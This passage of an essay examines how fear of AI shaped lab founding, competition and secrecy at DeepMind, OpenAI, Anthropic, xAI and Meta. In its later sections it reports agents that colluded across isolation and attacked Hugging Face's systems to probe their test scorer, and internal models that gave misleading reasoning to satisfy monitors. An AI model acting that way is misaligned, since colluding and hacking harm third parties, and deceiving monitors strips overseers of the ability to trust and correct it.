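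The auction also led Hassabis to sell DeepMind, though he had always told his staff that staying independent was the best way to keep the technology safe. He and his co-founders required that the buyer not put DeepMind's technology to military use and that an independent board oversee any AGI it built. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused these terms, so they sold to Google, for $650 million according to Metz and colleagues. Turning down the extra money is good evidence that the founders meant what they said. But the sale also joined the most ambitious AI lab to one of the world's richest companies, which frightened the people who started OpenAI.

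### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

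This is almost purely an argument for pre-emption. Public alarm also played some part. In a blog post three months earlier, Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Altman planned safeguards for the lab. In June he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a board of five should decide how to use the technology. By November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released anything that might endanger humanity. Musk had agreed to the June outline in his reply. Seven weeks after that reply, while planning a competitor to DeepMind, he was also helping to oversee DeepMind and attended the first meeting of its ethics board at SpaceX.

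In their emails, OpenAI's founders wrote more about who would control AI than about whether anyone could control it. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one. In the race models' terms, OpenAI began with high enmity toward DeepMind.

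OpenAI affected the competition for researchers immediately. On the day of its launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits large counter-offers. OpenAI responded by raising each founding member's $175,000 salary by $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The donors gave much less. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's figures, reports that Musk gave less than $45 million and everyone else gave more than $90 million.

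By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that progress depended on computing power, and Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. In July, two months after a DeepMind program beat the world's best Go player at a match in China, the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Musk forwarded the news. He predicted that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path for OpenAI from non-profit to company to government project.

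Money and control also mattered. While negotiating over a for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". Brockman and Sutskever told him he had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

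In January 2018 Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. The same email proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He seems to have meant both the promise and the plan to expand. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk the same day that a lab unable to compete seriously with Google might be making things worse by publishing research that Google could copy. Musk left OpenAI the next month, and in 2019 Microsoft supplied the $1 billion that OpenAI needed to grow.

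### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of stealing a charity, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. On 18 May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims and Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the original mission, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* points out, so the verdict is not evidence of anyone's sincerity.

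The testimony is more useful, but both sides had reasons to slant it. Musk needed to show that OpenAI was founded as a charitable response to danger. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the court OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life-forms. The two had quarrelled at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, and Metz and colleagues write that they stopped speaking soon afterwards. But in a deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said the friendship ended when he hired Sutskever away from Google, which was in December 2015. Altman's email about getting there before Google was also sent several weeks before the party.

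OpenAI's lawyers needed to show that Musk had sought power. They argued that he had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google and left when he couldn't control it (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). On his first day on the stand, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

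At the trial, Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and had opened an early dinner by asking whether Hassabis was evil, according to Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*. Fearing DeepMind as a rival, Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser close to Musk, begged him in February 2018 to find some way to slow Hassabis down, which she called the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted that he could. His remaining option was to build faster somewhere else, and he turned to Tesla.

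One undated exhibit combines several motives. Its writer says of the race with Hassabis, "gotta get there first", and a few lines later writes that being the kings of AI would not be so bad. PC Gamer attributes the note to Altman, but this is unconfirmed. The emails from 2015 remain the best evidence of why OpenAI began, because they were written before the correspondents started suing one another.

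### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models until late 2020, when he left with a group of colleagues. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic. Metz and colleagues report, citing five people, that Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial, and that before leaving, he and others had asked the board to remove Altman. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei called the story about the Microsoft deal false and said he had worked on commercialising GPT-3. He said the disagreement was over how to do it, and that arguing with someone else's vision was less productive than pursuing his own.

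In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained why it builds frontier models. It argued that some dangers appear only in large models, so researchers need such models to study those dangers, and that training the models is very expensive. A safety lab that accepts this argument needs either rich donors or customers.

The founders also had personal motives. A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima traces the tension between the two groups of founders to 2016, when Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and Brockman often visited. Brockman had tried to recruit Amodei for OpenAI's original team the year before. These friends could have fallen out over credit and authority even if they had agreed about safety.

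Anthropic's early money came largely from people worried about AI. Tallinn, who had already backed DeepMind, led Anthropic's first round of $124 million in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Most of the next round, $580 million in 2022, came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates, who gave heavily to effective altruist causes. Google and Amazon invested billions only after ChatGPT had shown there was a market.

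On the competition-first view, ordinary investors would have funded a similar number of labs anyway. Cohere, Adept, Inflection and Character.AI did raise large sums in these years without having safety as their main purpose. But none of them became a lasting rival to OpenAI and Google at the frontier, and in 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google hired away the leaders of Adept, Inflection and Character.AI respectively. Anthropic is therefore the strongest single case for the claim that fear added a competitor, because without concern about AI it might not exist, and another start-up might not have taken its place.

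### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and later that month signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. When he announced the company, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. He had also complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, and he had lost control of the leading lab just before it became enormously valuable. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyers called the suit an attempt to slow a rival. Musk denied this, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

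xAI's main contribution to the competition was money and speed. In 2024 it built a data centre with 100,000 chips in about four months, which gave other labs a reason to build faster. But it arrived after ChatGPT, when investors would have funded almost any credible founder, so concern about AI probably did little to determine whether the frontier had another well-financed lab.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company promised that a safe superintelligence would be its only goal and its first product. Sutskever hoped this would spare it the commercial pressure that had overtaken OpenAI. Yet the founders also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They raised $1 billion within three months. The company has probably had little effect on rivals' release dates, because it had nothing on sale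 for them to respond to, but it did compete with them for researchers and chips.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the charge of acceleration

Some people in the safety movement say that safety-minded researchers at OpenAI worked out how to scale up language models and showed everyone else how. This is a more specific accusation than that of founding too many labs.

In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI from human judgements, which they hoped could teach it goals too complicated to write down. People compare two attempts by a model at a task, a second model learns to predict which attempt they prefer, and the first is trained to score well on those predictions. To test the method on human values, the researchers needed a model that people could talk to, which gave Amodei a reason to help build larger versions of Alec Radford's GPT. OpenAI announced GPT-2, with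 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November over fears of misuse.

In January 2020 Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on "scaling laws". They found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and computing power grow. If nothing else limits the model, the error is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger has about 16% less error. A lab could therefore forecast the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager treat such confidence as the mark of a decisive race, so the paper may have made the race more dangerous as well as faster.

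GPT-3 followed that May with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI began selling access in June. In January 2022, after Amodei's group had left, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The smaller model had been trained with human feedback, a technique from safety research. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, used the same technique.

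One defense of this work is an argument Amodei reportedly made inside OpenAI, that the company should scale up quickly but release slowly because a lead would buy time for safety. This plan required OpenAI to keep its lead, but it published enough for others to follow. DeepMind dates Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

Christiano's defence of human feedback, in a 2023 essay, is harder to dismiss. He argued that without the technique, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. If he is right, a year's delay in 2022 might not have delayed later, more dangerous systems by a full year. Safety researchers could still have used the extra time.

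The safety researchers also don't deserve all the blame, or all the credit. Radford built the first GPT, and Sutskever had been arguing for enormous experiments since at least 2017. OpenAI would probably have scaled up its models without Amodei, though more slowly. But OpenAI was founded partly because of fear of AI, so this is a better defense of Amodei's group than of the movement they belonged to.

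### What ChatGPT changed

Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and had its own chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021. It didn't release LaMDA widely, partly because an unreliable chatbot could damage its reputation and its search business. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red". They announced a competitor, Bard, in February 2023, opened it to the public in March, and merged their two main AI labs in April. Metz and colleagues calculate that Google's shares were down 11% three months after ChatGPT's launch. Baidu introduced its own chatbot in March. Meta released its first Llama model to researchers in February and a version that businesses could use in July.

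This is good evidence that one product changed rivals' schedules by many months. Google's Gemini later forced OpenAI into a "code red" of its own, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of selling it. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic hastened ChatGPT's release even though it held back its own model. ChatGPT probably came out at most a few months earlier than it otherwise would have, because OpenAI already had GPT-4. Brockman and Altman had shown GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, when it got 59 of 60 questions right in an advanced biology test, and OpenAI released it in March 2023.

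### A race without these labs

A large-scale AI industry would have developed even if nobody had feared AI and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Google would still have had Hinton, the transformer and more computing power than anyone. An extract from Gary Rivlin's *AI Valley* in Big Think describes Google as the undisputed leader even after OpenAI's founding. Facebook also had its own lab, which is why Altman didn't expect Mark Zuckerberg to donate to OpenAI, according to October 2015 emails described by The Verge.

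These companies seem not to have been convinced that a giant language model was worth building and releasing. They could easily have afforded one, since outside estimates put the computing for GPT-3 at around $5 million, about a ninth of what Google paid for Hinton and his students.

The growth of models outside OpenAI gives a rough estimate of how much sooner a model of GPT-3's size appeared because of OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. A year later, Microsoft announced the largest model outside OpenAI, with 17 billion. At that pace, another developer would have matched GPT-3's size by about January 2021, eight months after GPT-3 appeared. This probably understates OpenAI's effect, because GPT-2 had inspired some of that growth and Microsoft was by then OpenAI's partner. Chinese developers also announced models larger than GPT-3 in 2021, but only after they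 had seen it.

For a chatbot to become popular, a company also had to be willing to release one. Meta put one online in August 2022. Character.AI, founded by two engineers who had left Google frustrated by its caution, opened its chatbot to the public that September, ten weeks before ChatGPT. Neither release depended on fear of an AI catastrophe, but both built on several years of work that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had encouraged.

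A reasonable inference is that OpenAI brought the commercial race forward by one to two years, though anything from six months to three years is plausible. Anthropic's net effect on when the race began was probably a few months at most. Anthropic has mattered more since 2023, as a strong competitor that pushes OpenAI and Google to release better models sooner, though nobody has measured how much sooner. DeepMind's effect is the hardest to estimate, because without it Musk and Altman might have had no one to race.

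The acceleration of one to two years in 2022 could have become smaller or larger by 2026. Chips were improving anyway, so companies that started later could have started with larger models and made up some of the difference. But ChatGPT also set off much of the spending on chips and data centres, which would have come later without it. A later race would also have had different leaders. Google was cautious about releasing chatbots when it had no serious competitor, but that caution protected its search business and might not have lasted once Meta or a Chinese company had a successful product.

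## Whether safety concern makes labs more secretive

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders promised to share their research. By March 2023 the company was selling access to GPT-4 and wouldn't disclose the model's size. Supporters of the backfire view attribute this kind of change to fear of AI, while supporters of the competition-first view attribute it to money. OpenAI has given both reasons, but this is weak evidence of its motives because a company that wants to keep its methods from rivals can always call them dangerous.

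It is more useful to look for cases where fear of misuse and commercial interest would lead a lab to hide different things. Fear of misuse is a reason to withhold instructions that a criminal could follow, but not to conceal which books a lab used as training data. A purely commercial lab would conceal its list of books, and might also conceal a safety technique that gave it an advantage.

### Sutskever's email

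On 2 January 2016, weeks after OpenAI promised openness, Hassabis, who ran its main rival, emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and "may increase the risk to the world". He recommended Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* to Musk. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

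Sutskever summarised the post's argument for Musk the same day. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed.

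Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) published the email to defend itself against Musk, the quotation in its main text stopped just before the brackets.

In 2016 Sutskever wanted openness because it helped OpenAI compete for researchers, and he expected safety concerns to end it. This is good evidence that worry about a catastrophe can lead to secrecy, because OpenAI was three weeks old and had almost nothing to protect. Hassabis's motives are harder to judge, because OpenAI's openness helped it compete with DeepMind for researchers but also let DeepMind read whatever OpenAI published.

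### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first acted on this reasoning in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, its training code and its training data. *Better language models and their implications*, by Amodei, Sutskever and five colleagues, attributes the decision to concern that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse, which are real harms but not catastrophic ones.

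OpenAI did publish a technical paper, the model's size, a description of its data, and a much smaller version that anyone could download. It also admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and gave the largest to selected partners for study. By August it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

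OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November. Its partners had found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest model's text. Other partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Competition doesn't explain well why OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months. The company wasn't selling the model, and it had told rivals enough to copy it. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the announcement probably did attract some of the people who replicated the model. But as far as anyone can tell, the caution was sincere, and OpenAI ended the delay when the evidence looked reassuring.

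In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI also quoted its 2018 charter, where it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

OpenAI reversed its approach to GPT-2 when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anyone could pay to use the model, but the company disclosed almost nothing about how it had built it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety.

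Sutskever was more specific on the day of GPT-4's release. He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that OpenAI was secretive mainly because it didn't want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models were capable enough to be very harmful. This is more convincing than most company statements about motives, since the safety explanation would have made OpenAI look better.

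The details support Sutskever. GPT-4 took so much computing power to train that the only people who could have followed the recipe in 2023 were at other well-funded companies and perhaps a few governments. But someone who considers those companies reckless would see keeping the recipe from them as a safety measure. OpenAI's founders had thought of DeepMind in roughly this way, so even an honest answer from Sutskever might not have separated competition from safety.

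Labs' silence about their training data is easier to explain. Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for copying their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion in 2025. A company facing such lawsuits has an obvious reason not to list the books it used, whether or not it worries about catastrophe.

### Meta closes its weights and reopens some

A lab that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and it gives away something that customers would otherwise pay for. For a leading lab, safety and profit therefore usually both favour keeping the weights private. After GPT-2, OpenAI didn't release the weights of another language model until August 2025.

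Meta is a useful comparison because Zuckerberg has worried less about catastrophe than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and for years he was the best-known defender of open weights. Meta nevertheless kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the model as the first product of a multibillion-dollar effort to keep pace with rivals.

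Four months later Meta changed direction again. It released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would also release the weights of a version of Muse Spark in the coming weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors that it could still compete.

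Safety concern explains very little of this. More plausibly, a company is most willing to give a model away when few people would pay for it, and Meta closed its weights when it hoped to be back at the frontier. If so, a lab with no safety concerns would still stop publishing weights once it took the lead.

### Measuring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of what AI companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model (such as data, computing power and cost), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use the model and what the company does about problems.

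Seven companies described their own practices, and the researchers collected public information about the other six, including Anthropic. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, and this process raised the scores by about 10 points on average.

IBM did best by far, with 95 points, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. The results for IBM and five frontier developers show how differently companies treat different kinds of information:

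| Company | Total score | How it acquired data | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more than Google and Meta about risks and safeguards, and less about data and computing power. This is close to the prediction in OpenAI's charter, and it partly supports the restraint view that worried labs will be more open about dangers. But each of the last two columns has only five indicators, so the difference between 60% and 20% is two indicators. xAI also doesn't fit the pattern, because Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and his company scored nothing on either subject.

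Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall overstates the loss of transparency, because the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made others harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some of the decline was real, however. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

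Anthropic and OpenAI, the more worried companies, lost 5 and 14 points, while Meta lost 29 and the French company Mistral lost 37. If alarm were driving the decline, the more worried companies should have lost more. The pattern points towards commercial motives, but with so few companies it is only suggestive.

Wan and colleagues mention two commercial reasons for secrecy about inputs. Companies face copyright lawsuits, and they now spend large sums on computing power and may regard this spending as a competitive advantage. Wan and colleagues don't think these reasons explain everything, because companies facing similar pressures disclose very different amounts. IBM may have been able to disclose so much because it had less to lose. It sells mainly to businesses, and it put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, which is tiny by the standards of frontier labs.

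*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) points out that companies can still justify withholding information by citing safety, security or privacy. That is reasonable for the details of a dangerous capability, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't disclose how much energy or water they used, unless the concern is that a rival might use those figures to estimate the size of a training run.

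### Models that few people can use

Concern matters more in decisions about who may use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and didn't make it generally available. Amazon's cloud service offered it only to organisations on an approved list. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the two companies gave priority to businesses that the internet depends on and to maintainers of widely used free software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

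Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling. Anyone could read about what Mythos could do, but very few people could check. The secrecy around GPT-4 was different, because anyone could use the model but OpenAI didn't disclose how it had made it.

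Anthropic has kept this policy for later versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to version 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations, although the company had hoped to make version 5 more widely available eventually. Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

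Restricting a model can also be good for business, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. Distillation means training a cheaper model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Meta used it to make Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against rivals who do it on a large scale.

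But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so it gives up a lot of revenue by keeping Mythos, its strongest, from most customers. This suggests that safety concern did influence the decision. A shortage of computing power might also have contributed, since a very large model is expensive to run for millions of users.

Labs also announce results from models that outsiders can't use. Mills reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians has proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. The problem, which concerns prime numbers, had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, but they can't learn from the proof how often the model fails or what else it can do. Such announcements are also good advertising,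 and the lab decides which of the model's abilities to reveal.

Some of the employees Mills interviewed thought it might never be safe to release models like these. Researchers used to monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it wrote before answering. According to her sources, the most advanced internal models now show less of their reasoning, and some have produced misleading explanations, apparently to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

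One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for specific uses such as science or business. Anthropic replied that its responsibility for a model begins in training and covers its own use of the model. The Hugging Face break-in supports this view. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had made the same argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

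Holding back a model can be both restraint and secrecy. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every four months, and for a year it releases none of them but uses them all for its own research. Criminals can't misuse the new models, and customers can't be harmed by relying on them. But by the end of the year, outside researchers are testing a model three generations behind the lab's newest, and legislators are basing rules on those tests, while the lab's own researchers have help that nobody else has. The public is safer from harm caused by released models, but less able to notice if an accident inside the lab is becoming likely.

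The lab could avoid much of this secrecy by publishing a model card or letting outsiders test the models, as OpenAI could have done after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and safeguard the most advanced models, especially those used internally. It acknowledges that companies must sometimes protect trade secrets, but says that withholding this information makes independent research harder.

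Worried employees have disclosed some of what the labs kept quiet. The public learned about the debate over internal models because more than two dozen people talked to a reporter. IBTimes UK reports that Representative Greg Casar then called for Americans to hear from the employees directly. Executives may respond by telling fewer employees what the strongest models can do, which would protect secrets but also exclude some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

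### Reporting accidents

OpenAI has been open about its accidents but slow to disclose them. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked its systems. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. It admitted this publicly the next day.

On 26 August OpenAI and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. Few companies have let outsiders publish so much about such an embarrassing failure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked.

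Months passed before OpenAI told Australia about the breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The delay could have come from a long investigation, cautious lawyers, embarrassment, or a wish to fix a weakness before anyone else used it. The company could have had any of these reasons without fearing a catastrophe, but patients and officials needed to know about the breach regardless.

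The difference between the two cases suggests that outside pressure matters at least as much as a lab's own attitude. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so staying silent would have been a large risk for OpenAI, because someone else might have traced the agents back to it. An organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't apply that pressure.

Public alarm could lead labs to report more incidents or fewer. When people are frightened, every accident a company admits becomes an argument for stopping its work, so executives are less willing to admit the next one. But frightened people also demand reports, and journalists, officials and investors are more likely to read them. Since 1976, US aviation has tried to make pilots more willing to admit mistakes by letting them report confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. AI labs would need a stricter version,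 because a company shouldn't be able to hide a breach from its victims by reporting it confidentially to someone else.

### What concern has made public

Concern about AI has also led labs to publish documents they would otherwise have had little reason to write. OpenAI released a system card, its name for a model card, about GPT-4's dangers alongside a technical report that left out how it had built the model. Critics found plenty of material in that card and its successors, which contained very little that would help rivals train a better model.

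*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) checked the latest system cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for five kinds of information about how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. It most praises OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reported how much a monitor gains from reading that reasoning. No developer had included this in a standard release before. This information probably matters very little to people choosing a chatbot, but a great deal to those who worry about losing control of AI.

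Such documents have serious limits. Wan and colleagues found that companies often explain their tests too vaguely for others to repeat them, and that none adequately discloses how far its test questions overlap with its training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without being especially capable. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. Laws now require companies to disclose some of this information, so a new system card is weaker evidence of voluntary openness than the one for GPT-4 was.

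Embedded evaluators could check more than the companies choose to publish. The audit recommends repeating it with people who work inside the labs or with an independent verification organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, though thezvi doubts that the evaluators are getting all of it. Even full access would make the labs less secretive only if the evaluators were allowed to tell people outside the labs what they found.

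### Competition as a cause of secrecy

Competition explains secrecy about methods better than alarm about AI risk does. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on all 34 of the index's indicators about what goes into a model, and neither is known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Google also became more secretive after it began to face a serious competitor. It had published the transformer in 2017, but the Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that February to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products.

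Ordinary competition is enough to make a company keep trade secrets, even if it isn't racing. Competition can also make companies more open. OpenAI published research to attract staff, and Meta gave away model weights when it was behind. On the competition-first view, then, leaders will usually hide their methods, while companies trying to catch up will sometimes share theirs. This fits most of the record, apart from GPT-2 and Mythos.

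Fear of AI may still have caused some of this secrecy indirectly. If it led people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, it gave Google two more rivals to keep secrets from. Dean changed the policy less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Supporters of the backfire view can reasonably cite this, but it concerns the founders' decisions, which quieter public warnings in 2023 would not have changed.

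### What openness does to a race

Even if competition causes most of the secrecy, secrecy might still make the race safer. Bostrom (2017) examined this possibility in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness was mostly good in the short term because it let more people use and improve the technology, but he was much less sure about its effects shortly before very advanced AI is developed.

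His main worry was that openness about science and source code would let others catch up with the leader. A lab that is 12 months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe can do that work and still finish first. But if it has published so much that its lead is only three months, a rival that skips the safety work will overtake it. Publishing research might also speed up the whole field and leave everyone less time to prepare.

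Bostrom thought openness about capabilities might have a similar effect, though he was less confident about that, and models of information in races give mixed results. He was more positive about sharing safety techniques, which help whoever wins, and about developers being open about their goals. Openness about science also makes it harder for one small group to control the technology, a benefit he took seriously. Someone who fears a dictatorship more than an accident could accept his whole analysis and still want labs to publish.

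He also pointed out that the answer depends on whose interests count. Faster progress could help people alive today, some of whom might otherwise die before AI produces better medicine. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has more reason to accept a delay if it lowers the risk of losing everything.

The argument for secrecy depends on the leading lab using its lead for safety. The lab could just as easily use the extra time to get further ahead, and if it keeps everything secret, outsiders will struggle to tell which it is doing. That is a strong reason for labs to disclose their safety work and delays, even if they hide their methods.

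Secrecy also has to be effective to protect a lab's lead. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, and spies can steal methods and weights. Frontier labs already hide most of their methods, yet Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind closed ones. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would have used up more than a third of such a lead.

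## Whether alarm brings AI under military and state control

A company that wants to keep its model weights from foreign spies may need its own government's help. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, made this one of his main arguments for a national AI project. He gave people who feared AI and people who feared China a common reason to want the state involved.

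### Proposals for a national project

Aschenbrenner thought AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. He thought a country with superintelligence could overwhelm any country without it. He also thought the labs' security was so poor that China could steal their methods and weights, and that only a government could protect them. He therefore expected the US government to bring the leading labs into a government project by 2027 or 2028, and believed it should.

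He also worried that people might lose control of superintelligence, and argued that a comfortable lead over China would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to make the technology safe. But his case for a national project depends mainly on rivalry with China. It would be much weaker without that rivalry, since a regulator could simply order American labs to slow down. The worry about losing control adds little to the case, because the military advantage and the risk of theft would remain without it. Still, people who feared superintelligence had done a lot to spread the idea that it was possible.

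In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal without expressing the same worry. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. It also called for long-term federal contracts for leading AI and cloud companies. Commercial interest may have influenced the proposal, since one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp.

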